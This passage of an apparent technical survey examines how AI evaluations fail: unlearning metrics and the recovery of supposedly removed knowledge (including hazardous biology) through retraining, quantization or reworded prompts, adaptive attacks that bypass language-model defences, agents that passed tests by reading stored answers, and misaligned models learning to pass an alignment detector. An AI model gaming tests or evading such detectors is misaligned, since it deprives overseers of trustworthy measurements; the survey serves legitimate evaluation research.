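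Their remedy, CONFS, prompts the model for information about a person, turns the replies into short-answer questions, and discards answers that the model does not give consistently. With gradient ascent on TOFU, the answers meant to be retained had a probability of 0.62 under CONFS, compared with 0.53 when the forget set was built from the model's free recall. The probability of the answers meant to be forgotten was also lower, at 0.37 compared with 0.54. But by the researchers' diagnostic, 54 percent of the CONFS forget set was still facts the model had never learned, down from 91 percent with free recall. CONFS also can't find knowledge that the model doesn't reveal when prompted.

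### Forgetting too little and too much

Even a forget set with the right facts covers only some ways of asking about them. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, distinguish under-forgetting, where a fact resurfaces when someone asks differently, from over-forgetting, where the model loses things it should have kept. Their dataset, SUITE, measures both on four real topics with 25 facts each. One topic is the 1986 Challenger disaster, for which they ask about each fact in three ways:

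- Direct questions name the topic, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart.
- Reverse questions give the fact and ask for the topic, such as which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds.
- Indirect questions need an extra step of reasoning, such as how far into its flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred.

A fact counts as forgotten only if no paraphrase of the question reveals it. The table gives the percentage of facts that a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model still revealed. The training data for every column but the last contained only direct questions and facts on related subjects. The last column used SUITE's own training data, which adds reverse questions and a wider range of facts to keep.

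| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question | Any question, trained on SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 12 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

On direct questions alone, RMU looks almost perfect, but the model still revealed every fact in some other way. Peleg and colleagues found that RMU reacted to every capitalized "Challenger" but not to lowercase "challenger". It had apparently tied the scrambling to the word, so questions that omit the word don't trigger it. Reverse questions may overstate the leak, since a model could guess "Challenger" from a mention of a shuttle breaking apart. Indirect questions don't have this weakness, and they alone raised RMU's figure from 4 to 80 percent.

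The same models also forgot too much. The original model answered 44 percent of the questions about the shuttle Challenger that were unrelated to the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Training on the narrower data reduced this to 16 percent with NPO and to zero with the other three methods in the table. Most methods also failed on a question about the letters in the word "Challenger".

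Better data helped every method except RMU. With gradient ascent and a retain loss, the model's score on the full set of questions about knowledge it should keep rose from 23.8 to 45.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the original model. With NPO, the model forgot far more of the targeted knowledge, but its score on the questions about knowledge it should keep fell slightly, from 40.8 to 39.8 percent.

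JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains the model to give a specific refusal, which they took from the original model's replies to questions about things that don't exist. This gives the forget loss a definite target that a model without the knowledge could plausibly produce. After unlearning all four topics in turn, the Llama model revealed 3 percent of the facts and gave no gibberish. On the forgotten topics, 84 percent of its answers were gibberish with gradient ascent and a retain loss, and 25 percent were with NPO. JensUn++ still removed some of the most closely related knowledge, lowering accuracy on it from 44.0 to 38.7 percent.

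## Measuring whether knowledge was removed

After running an unlearning method, a developer has to find out whether it worked. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If an unlearning process $U$ has removed this fact from the parameters $\theta$, nobody could tell from the new parameters whether the right answer was 1948 or, say, 1949. In symbols,

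$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the right answer and $I$, the mutual information, is how much one quantity reveals about the other. Nobody can calculate this for a large language model, so researchers ask the model questions instead. A forgetting metric is therefore a second surrogate, on top of the loss that trained the model to forget. A low score on a few questions stands in for absence from the parameters, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out that existing evaluations don't verify the removal itself.

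### The main kinds of metric

Some metrics compare the model's answer with the right one. ROUGE measures how much of the wording they share, so a wrong answer can score well if its phrasing is similar. If the right answer is "She was born in Taipei", the wrong answer "She was born in Lisbon" still matches four of its five words. Extraction strength measures how little of the answer a model has to see before it can complete the rest exactly. A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer has an extraction strength of 0.75.

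Other metrics use the probability that the model gives to the answer. The truth ratio compares a paraphrase of the right answer with a similar wrong one:

$$\text{truth ratio} = \frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{right}) + p(\text{wrong})}$$

Membership inference tests whether an attacker can distinguish the forget set from similar text the model never saw, usually by comparing the model's confidence on each. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 means the attacker can only guess. Comparable unseen text is hard to find, so some benchmarks compare the score with a retrained model's score rather than with 0.5.

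A fourth group of metrics examines internal activations. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's output layer to the activations of an earlier layer. This can reveal an answer that the model computes partway through and then suppresses.

A model can score well on plainly worded questions and still reveal what it was meant to forget. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a model that had unlearned 1 percent of TOFU's invented authors had a "forget quality" of 0.999. This is the p-value of a test comparing its truth ratios with a retrained model's, and it means the test found practically no difference. That is weak evidence of forgetting, because 1 percent of TOFU is only 40 questions and so small a test can easily miss a difference. Reworded questions still extracted information 74.7 percent of the time on average, though a response counted as a success if a judge scored its leakage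 above only 0.2 out of 1. A prompt that claimed authority recovered an author's birthplace exactly. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, similarly found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstated the success of unlearning hazardous knowledge, because it ignores what the model writes freely.

### Testing the metrics on known models

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested 12 metrics on versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model whose knowledge they controlled. The target facts were the answers to TOFU's 400 questions about 20 of its authors. They trained 30 models on these facts, presented as the original answers, paraphrases or biographies. They trained another 30 without the facts, some only on TOFU's other authors and the rest also on wrong answers to the target questions or biographies of real celebrities.

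Faithfulness is the metric's AUC for separating the two groups.

To measure robustness, the researchers used about 400 unlearned models from eight methods. For each metric, they kept only models that the metric classed as having forgotten and that retained at least 80 percent of their general ability. They then retrained these models for one pass through the forget set, and did the same to a model that had never seen it. If $g_{\mathrm{unl}}$ and $g_{\mathrm{ret}}$ are the resulting rises in the metric for the unlearned and never-trained models, and $m$ and $m'$ are the unlearned model's scores before and after a reduction to 4-bit precision, the two robustness scores are

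$$R = \min\left(1, \frac{g_{\mathrm{ret}}}{g_{\mathrm{unl}}}\right), \qquad Q = \min\left(1, \frac{m}{m'}\right)$$

(The paper prints the second fraction upside down, which would reward metrics for missing the knowledge.)

| Metric | Faithfulness | Relearning, $R$ | Quantization, $Q$ | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
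| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

ROUGE's faithfulness of 0.79 means that it scores a model with the knowledge lower than one without it in about a fifth of pairs. For a single model, a relearning score of 0.48 would mean that its ROUGE rose about twice as much during relearning as that of the model never trained on the knowledge. Many such models had been classed as having forgotten based on their ROUGE, although they still had an advantage in relearning. A quantization score of 0.93 would mean that ROUGE rose by about 8 percent at lower precision, for example from 0.25 to 0.27, so quantization seldom changed whether a model was classed as having forgotten.

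The faithfulness test compares models that learned the facts with models that never saw them. It omits the hardest case, models that learned the facts and then learned to suppress them. A metric can therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly and still miss suppressed knowledge, as the truth ratio's low relearning score suggests. The study also covers only one small model and one benchmark.

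The choice of metrics can reverse a ranking of unlearning methods. Dorna and colleagues first ranked eight methods by a combined score for forgetting and general ability, and gradient ascent with a retain loss came first with 0.87. It came last with 0.009 when they added privacy to the score, measured by how closely membership inference scores matched those of a retrained model. Its forgetting score was 0.97, compared with 0.31 for the retrained model, so it had forgotten far more than it should have.

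### What a relearning test can prove

A relearning test needs a comparison model that was never trained on the unlearned answers, because retraining would teach the answers to that model too. Suppose brief retraining raises an unlearned model's accuracy from 25 to 70 percent. If the same retraining raises the comparison model's accuracy from 25 to 65 percent, the unlearned model had almost no head start. If the comparison model reaches only 30 percent, the unlearned model probably retained most of the answers.

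*BLADE*, for example, had almost no leakage on ordinary TOFU questions but did worse after one pass of retraining on the forget set. This result is hard to interpret without the same test on a model that never saw the forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes that comparison. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO quickly recovered the answers. The paper's own method resisted retraining better, but not as well as a model retrained from scratch without the forget set.

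To avoid teaching the model the tested answers, Deeb and Roger split the facts targeted for unlearning into five groups, retrain the model on four and test it on the fifth. The facts are meant to be independent, such as the years of unrelated historical events, so learning some shouldn't help with the others. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on that group after the same retraining.

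For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU and gradient ascent with a retain loss. Guessing inflates this ratio. If the original model scores 60 percent on four-option questions, a model with no knowledge would still have a recovery rate of about 42 percent, but 88 percent is far above that. In a control experiment, a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays was retrained on some of them, and its accuracy on the held-out birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent.

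For birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35 percent for the other two methods. TOFU also adds its facts by fine-tuning, so its results may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts learned in pretraining.

The facts in a benchmark may also not be independent of each other. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU. The model's accuracy on held-out questions about other invented authors rose significantly. It had never been trained on facts about these authors, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions were written. A relearning test on such data would wrongly count this improvement as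 recovered knowledge.

They raise a similar concern about optimized prompts. They estimate that a 100-token prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, and that an earlier attack's correct answers on a test of hazardous biology amounted to only about 1,430 bits. The prompt was therefore large enough to hold the answers, but this doesn't show that it did, and the attackers had optimized it on fewer than ten examples.

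Some recoveries are too large for teaching to be a plausible explanation. Feng and colleagues cite a test by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU reduced a model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.4 to 29.9 percent, and training on five examples from the retain set raised it back to 62.4 percent. In Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, accuracy partly recovered without any attempt to restore the knowledge. Gradient ascent lowered a model's accuracy on biology questions from 64.0 to 36.3 percent, but it rose to 41.1 percent when the researchers unlearned chemistry and to 44.7 percent when they unlearned physics.

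If a model relearns removed knowledge faster than a new model learns it, something useful remains in its parameters, but not necessarily the specific facts. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. When they retrained both on Korean, the bilingual model still learned it much faster. A new network trained on the same outputs learned Korean at about the oracle's speed, so the bilingual model's advantage came from its old parameters. The test can't distinguish remembered sentences from general knowledge of Korean grammar.

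Slow recovery is weaker evidence, because a badly damaged model also relearns slowly. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), retraining after RMU raised accuracy on hazardous questions by 27 percentage points. Some other models recovered little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed. Deeb and Roger expect that their test would fail if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, which might happen. Pal adds that retraining on related data and fine-tuning on unrelated data expose different weaknesses, so a model can pass one test and fail the other.

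### Why lower precision can restore answers

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. With $N$ bits, the simplest version rounds every weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the largest weight is 200, so the step between rounded values is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits both values round to 0 and the change disappears, but at 8 bits they round to 3.1 and 4.7. If weights are spread evenly, a change of 0.5 alters the rounded value of 2 percent of them at 4 bits and 32 percent at 8 bits. Unlearning usually makes small changes, because developers use low learning rates and a retain loss to protect the model's other abilities.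 The rounded unlearned model can therefore be almost the same as the rounded original.

The table shows how closely the models' continuations of Harry Potter passages matched the books' text, measured by ROUGE out of 100. Both retain losses limit the KL divergence from the original model on other text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
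| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain loss | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Across the methods with a retain loss, models kept an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits. Rounding to 4 bits adds no information about the books and didn't raise the retrained model's score, so the text must still have been in the parameters. This is clearer evidence than relearning provides.

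Passing the test proves much less. Gradient ascent alone passes because it destroys all the model's abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried a higher learning rate on the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. With gradient ascent and the same retain loss, this gave a score of 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. The larger weight changes survived rounding, but the text may still be in the model and only be harder to recover.

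The effect also varies between settings. ROUGE barely changed at 4 bits in *OpenUnlearning*, although Dorna and colleagues chose models unlearned at a low learning rate, where recovery should be easiest. They used a different rounding scheme and tested on invented authors instead of books.

### Related material

A model could forget a novel's sentences and still know its plot. In *The Erasure Illusion* (December 2025), Jia, Li and colleagues tested this with new sentences related to the forget set. They fine-tuned the original model on the forget set, generated sentences that became more likely as a result, and kept fluent ones whose internal representations were far from those of the forget set. They argue that a metric that measures loss of knowledge should score these sentences and the forget set similarly.

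The study used two methods to unlearn a fantasy novel, toxic comments and biological weapons knowledge separately from three models, which gave 18 unlearned models. Scoring each with seven metrics gave 126 comparisons between the forget set and related sentences. In 77 of them (61.1 percent), the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. These differences were most common for the novel, at 38 of 42 comparisons, against 17 for the toxic comments and 22 for the weapons data. In 68 of the 77 cases, the related sentences seemed less forgotten than the forget set. In the other nine they seemed more forgotten, and eight of those came from one membership inference metric.

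Jia and colleagues selected sentences on which they expected the metrics to fail, so the 61 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary related text. The metrics may also have been right to give different scores if unlearning removed the novel's sentences but not its plot. A retrained model would help settle this, since it might also assign high probability to some of the related sentences. In an earlier experiment, the researchers trained the model on fan fiction as well as the novel, so even perfect removal of the novel would have left much of the related knowledge in place.

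### Measuring depth by activation patching

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, May 2026) tests whether the original model can still read an answer from the unlearned model's activations. Its unlearning depth score uses the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained one.

The original model first processes a question and its answer. At one layer, the researchers replace its activations at the positions that predict the answer with the retrained model's. The answer's average log-probability per token falls by an amount $a_l$, which shows how much the original model knows at layer $l$ that the retrained one doesn't. They then repeat this with the unlearned model's activations to get a second fall, $b_l$. Over the layers where $a_l$ exceeds 0.05, the score is

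$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l a_l \,\min\big(1, \max(0,\, b_l / a_l)\big)}{\sum_l a_l}$$

A score of 1 means the unlearned model's activations are as uninformative as the retrained model's, and a score of 0 means the knowledge is intact. For example, if the first falls at two layers are 1.0 and 3.0 and the second falls at those layers are 0.5 and 0.6, the score is $(0.5 + 0.6)/4 = 0.275$.

Lee, Kim and Jo used Dorna and colleagues' design to compare 20 metrics on 150 unlearned models. They changed the robustness formulas to penalize falls in a metric as well as rises, because quantization can lower ROUGE just by damaging the model's writing. The table includes the three best and two worst metrics.

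| Metric | Faithfulness | Relearning | Quantization | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning depth score | 0.971 | 0.900 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.812 | 0.959 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.770 | 0.970 | 0.875 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.203 | 0.934 | 0.456 |
| ROUGE on paraphrased questions | 0.832 | 0.064 | 0.951 | 0.209 |
| Similarity of activation geometry (CKA) | 0.648 | 0.013 | 0.997 | 0.051 |

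Extraction strength was the best output-based metric in both studies, which makes it a reasonable choice for developers who can't examine a model's activations. Small differences between metrics are less reliable, since the faithfulness of exact memorization, another overlap metric, was 0.90 in the first study and 0.82 in the second, even though both used the same design.

The logit lens can fail when unlearning changes how a model represents an answer without removing it. In one example, where the answer was "historical fiction", the logit lens put erasure at 0.80, while the depth score put it at 0.21. But an ordinary probability test would probably also have detected the remaining knowledge, because the answer's log-probability per token at the last layer had fallen by only 0.44, compared with 1.71 for the retrained model.

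A high depth score means that the original model can't produce the answer from the activations. This could happen because unlearning scrambled the activations, even if the parameters still contain the knowledge. The score is also capped at 1, so it can't detect excessive forgetting. All 150 models learned the facts by fine-tuning, so the findings may not apply to knowledge from pretraining. The score requires a retrained model, but this is less of a problem than it seems, because ranking the models by the second fall alone gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.994).

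### Which standard fits which use

Researchers disagree about what should count as successful unlearning, partly because they want it for different purposes. If people can use a model only through its developer's service, and the worry is that it will reveal something in conversation, it may be enough that the model doesn't reveal it when questioned. The test should include rewordings and jailbreaks, since users will try them. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require full removal, but they prefer to test for full removal because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and easy to overestimate.

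Resistance to retraining matters when anyone can download the parameters or customers can fine-tune the model, especially if the knowledge is dangerous. No unlearning method can stop people from teaching a model the knowledge again, so a realistic target is for it to relearn no faster than a model that never had the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues reached this target on small language and arithmetic tasks by adding noise to an unlearned model's parameters and then training it to reproduce its outputs from before the noise. This took 60 to 80 percent of the computation needed to retrain from scratch. Tests for dangerous subjects should also include related material, because the forget set is only a sample of what the developer wants to remove.

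Matching a retrained model is a suitable standard for requests to delete personal data, such as those under the EU's data protection law. Forgetting too much also fails this standard, as in the earlier example of the patient in Leeds. Retaining knowledge of related material is acceptable if the retrained model would also have it.

This standard has a theoretical limit. According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), if a model was trained in stages, as language models usually are, a method that uses only gradients from the forget set and doesn't depend on the order in which the model learned its data can't guarantee a match with retraining. Developers can add retain data to the method, but the amount needed typically grows as the data become more varied. Otherwise they must accept a looser standard.

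## How surrogates are tested and how the tests fail

Researchers who study unlearning can check a metric by trying it on models whose knowledge they control. There are several other ways to test surrogates, and each can rule out only some failures.

### What each test can rule out

The most direct test for a specification gap is to set the surrogate to its optimum and check whether the goal is met. Zhu and colleagues did this for the fixed-opening attack and ruled out poor search as the cause of the attack's failures. The test works only if researchers can construct the optimum. It is inconclusive if the surrogate has several optima, as DPO's loss can, because some may meet the goal and others may not.

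If nobody can construct the optimum, researchers can track the surrogate and a separate reference score during optimization, as Gao and colleagues did for reward models. A single measurement at the end would not show whether the reference score was still rising or had already peaked. Researchers can also keep a stronger evaluator out of training, like the panel used to measure the exploitation rate, or test the measurement method on models whose true state they know, as in the study of metric faithfulness. In adaptive evaluation, they design attacks for the defence they are testing instead of using a fixed set.

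| Test | Gap it can reveal | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the surrogate to its optimum and inspect the goal | Specification | Low if researchers can construct the optimum | Failures of the search |
| Track surrogate and reference scores throughout optimization | Specification, and optimization if the surrogate stops improving early | A reference score at every checkpoint | Errors that both scores share, and anything after the last checkpoint |
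| Keep a stronger evaluator out of training | Measurement | More expensive grading, or human labels | Errors that both evaluators share |
| Use models whose true state researchers know | Measurement | Building or training the models | Real failures that differ from the planted ones |
| Adaptive evaluation | Optimization (a weak attack), and so measurement (an inflated robustness figure) | Skilled work on each defence, and computation | Attacks that nobody thought of |

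Most of these tests still need some way to measure the goal. As the judge audits showed, that instrument may itself be inaccurate.

### Why a correlation measured beforehand is not enough

Developers often justify a surrogate by its correlation with the goal on ordinary examples. Optimization selects unusual examples, where the correlation can be much lower. Suppose a surrogate score $S$ and the goal $G$ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.80. Then

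$$G = 0.8\,S + 0.6\,E$$

where $E$ is independent noise with standard deviation 1. Now keep only the 1 percent of answers with the highest surrogate scores. Within this group, the standard deviation $u$ of the surrogate is only 0.311, but the noise is as large as before. The correlation in the group is therefore

$$\rho' = \frac{0.8\,u}{\sqrt{0.8^2u^2 + 0.6^2}} = \frac{0.249}{0.650} \approx 0.38$$

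Among the top 0.01 percent, it is about 0.29.

The selected answers are still good, averaging 2.1 standard deviations above the mean on the goal, but the surrogate is now poor at identifying the best of them. If we draw two answers from the whole population, the one with the higher surrogate score is better about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent if we draw both from the top 1 percent.

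This decline occurs even if the surrogate has no flaw to exploit. If it has one, a nearly perfect correlation may offer no protection. In the earlier example, a reward model gives its top score to a kind of nonsense written once in 10,000 attempts. If the quality of ordinary answers averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is 0.999, but best-of-$n$ sampling still returns the nonsense once $n$ is large enough.

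*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this distinction to define reward hacking. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward under the starting policy, and hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes under typical human driving, but a policy could still hack this proxy by optimizing it and doing worse than human drivers. The threshold is clear but lenient, because a policy that raises the true reward a lot and then loses most of that gain doesn't count as hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the accompanying remedy, a penalty that keeps the policy closer to its starting point when the correlation is weaker.

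The correlation also depends on which examples researchers include. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found that outliers often led to false confidence in automatic metrics for machine translation. Suppose four translation systems have metric and human scores of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the correlation is zero. Adding one terrible system with scores of (−5, −5) raises it to 0.96, although the metric still can't rank the other four.

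### The gradient-masking checklist

Another approach is to look for signs that a test has gone wrong. For gradient masking, Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms:

- An attack with one step succeeds more often than an attack with many steps, which suggests that the longer search gets stuck.
- An attack that can't see inside the network succeeds more often than one that can.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still fails on some images, even though it could turn every image solid grey.
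- Random sampling finds adversarial examples when a gradient-based attack does not.
- Allowing larger changes to the image doesn't raise the success rate.

They warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five symptoms as proof that a defence did not rely on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. According to its original paper, this defence shows none of the symptoms.

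Popovic and colleagues tested it on photographs from 100 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Under ten-step PGD, an adversarially trained network was 50.9 percent accurate without the noise and 60.4 percent accurate with it. When the attack averaged the slope over 25 random draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 42.6 percent, so the noise had made it less robust. The same reversal occurred in all 16 of their ten-step PGD comparisons, across two network designs. They rely on the original paper's clean checklist result and don't report rerunning the checklist on their own networks.

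Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, calls the checklist crude because it gives mostly yes/no answers, while masking is a matter of degree. One network Gomes tested, trained with Feature Scatter, comes close to passing. An unlimited attack reduced its accuracy to zero, larger changes to the input did more damage, and an attack without gradients beat PGD by only half a percentage point. Yet the network's accuracy was 67.5 percent under PGD and 39.0 percent under AutoAttack.

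Masking can also appear in networks that nobody designed to be robust. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) studied a training method that protects the privacy of training data by limiting the size of gradients and adding noise to them. At some settings, PGD's success rate against one network design stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100 percent, but this plateau did not appear in a second design. Earlier researchers had taken results like the plateau as a sign of robustness.

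The absence of known symptoms is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Suppose that seven in nine defences mask their gradients, as in the 2018 study, and that a checklist catches 60 percent of these and never flags a sound defence. Of every nine defences, the two sound ones and an average of 2.8 masked ones would pass, so a defence that passes would still have a 58 percent chance of relying on masking. The 60 percent is hypothetical, and nobody knows the true figure for a new kind of defence.

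### Planting a failure for the test to find

A stronger check is to plant a failure and see whether the test detects it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this for attacks on image classifiers. They keep every layer of the defended network except the last and generate many altered versions of one image, some with small changes and others with the largest change the attacker may make. They then train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly, so every version with the largest change is an adversarial example by construction. If the original attack can't find any adversarial example in this modified network, its failure on the original network is weak evidence that the defense works.

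The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the check. But an attack that passes may still be too weak for the real network, where adversarial examples could be harder to find than the planted ones. Zimmermann and colleagues also run a purely random search to measure how easy the planted examples are to find.

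The same idea works for AI agents. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that passed every test by reading stored answers, although their true pass rate was 68 percent. Wahi now adds "canary" cases that no agent can pass honestly, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

### Adaptive evaluation

Passing a fixed set of attacks shows only that a defence stops those attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an evaluation must also include attacks designed to defeat the particular defence. They assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep some information secret, such as fresh random numbers, but only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system.

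Deliberate search matters because random testing usually misses rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences that their designers tested adaptively rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all 13 of the recent defences they examined. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

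One of these defences rejected an image if adding noise changed the network's scores too much. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4 percent of adversarial examples. Standard attacks tend to produce images that the network classifies either with unusually high confidence or by a narrow margin, and both kinds are easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered an image until its raw scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The altered images always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected only 17 percent of them, or 10 percent with a more elaborate detector. When they also made the attack robust to noise, the defence detected none.

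The old attacks had optimized the wrong quantity, which is a specification gap. Tramèr and colleagues therefore advise attackers to choose a consistent loss, meaning one that would produce a successful attack if optimized perfectly. Another defence had an optimization gap because its network's output jumped after tiny changes to the image, which made its gradients useless. Combined with adversarial training, this defence had a reported accuracy of 50 percent, but its accuracy fell to 0.16 percent when the attack averaged gradients over 20,000 random changes at each step.

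The 2020 paper's conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated now looks too strong. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that builds attacks from components of earlier ones. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0 and 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or better on the rest. People still have to invent new components.

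Language-model defences have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) found that adaptive attacks could bypass 12 published defences, although the original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) gives an example from privacy research, where an attacker tries to infer from a model's token vocabulary whether particular data were used in training. Removing the most revealing tokens reduced the attack's AUC to 0.548, close to guessing. But the removals also left traces, and an attack that looked for them reached an AUC of 0.694.

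An adaptive test also needs a large enough search. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked reward models and search-ranking models by editing text to raise its score. They tried 256 candidate edits per step for up to 512 steps, because smaller searches made the models look more robust than they were. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others.

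### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

A simple formula estimates how much shared mistakes, like those of the jailbreak judges, reduce the evidence from several judges. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\bar\rho}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges made from five small open models with two prompts each. By this formula, the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The formula describes the precision of their average error rate, so it doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace all ten.

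Ignoring the correlation can make a difference between two systems look significant when it isn't. In one comparison of 100 pairs of answers, the ten judges cast 1,000 votes. Treating all the votes as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96, while treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52.

Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93 percent accurate on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges that are each wrong 8 percent of the time would both be wrong on about 0.6 percent of pairs. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5 percent, so when one judge is wrong, the other probably is too.

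Wrong reference labels could explain part of this, since accurate judges will all be marked wrong when the label is wrong. If 4 percent of the labels were wrong and the judges' real mistakes were independent, their measured errors would still have a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10 percent of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among the ten smaller judges. But adding label errors doesn't show how removing the existing ones would change the correlation, especially for more accurate judges.

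It is also unclear how much choosing judges from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations between models from the same developer, while Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models used as graders repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized decision model. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, combining strong and weak judges reduced the correlation but did not improve on the accuracy of the strongest judges. A majority vote of 11 mixed judges was 91.5 percent accurate, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone.

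### When a check becomes a target

The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares two ways to use a test for whether a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developer intended. In the post's example, 10 percent of training methods produce an aligned model. The test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass.

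If the developer penalizes models for failing the test during training, misaligned models will probably learn to pass without becoming aligned, so only about 10 percent of passing models will be aligned. If the developer instead tests finished models and discards those that fail, 180 of every 1,000 models will pass, and half of those will be aligned. The developer will have to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes.

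A weaker test gives a smaller gain. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2 percent of the models that pass will be aligned. One commenter points out that the training methods may also succeed or fail together, in which case trying another adds little.

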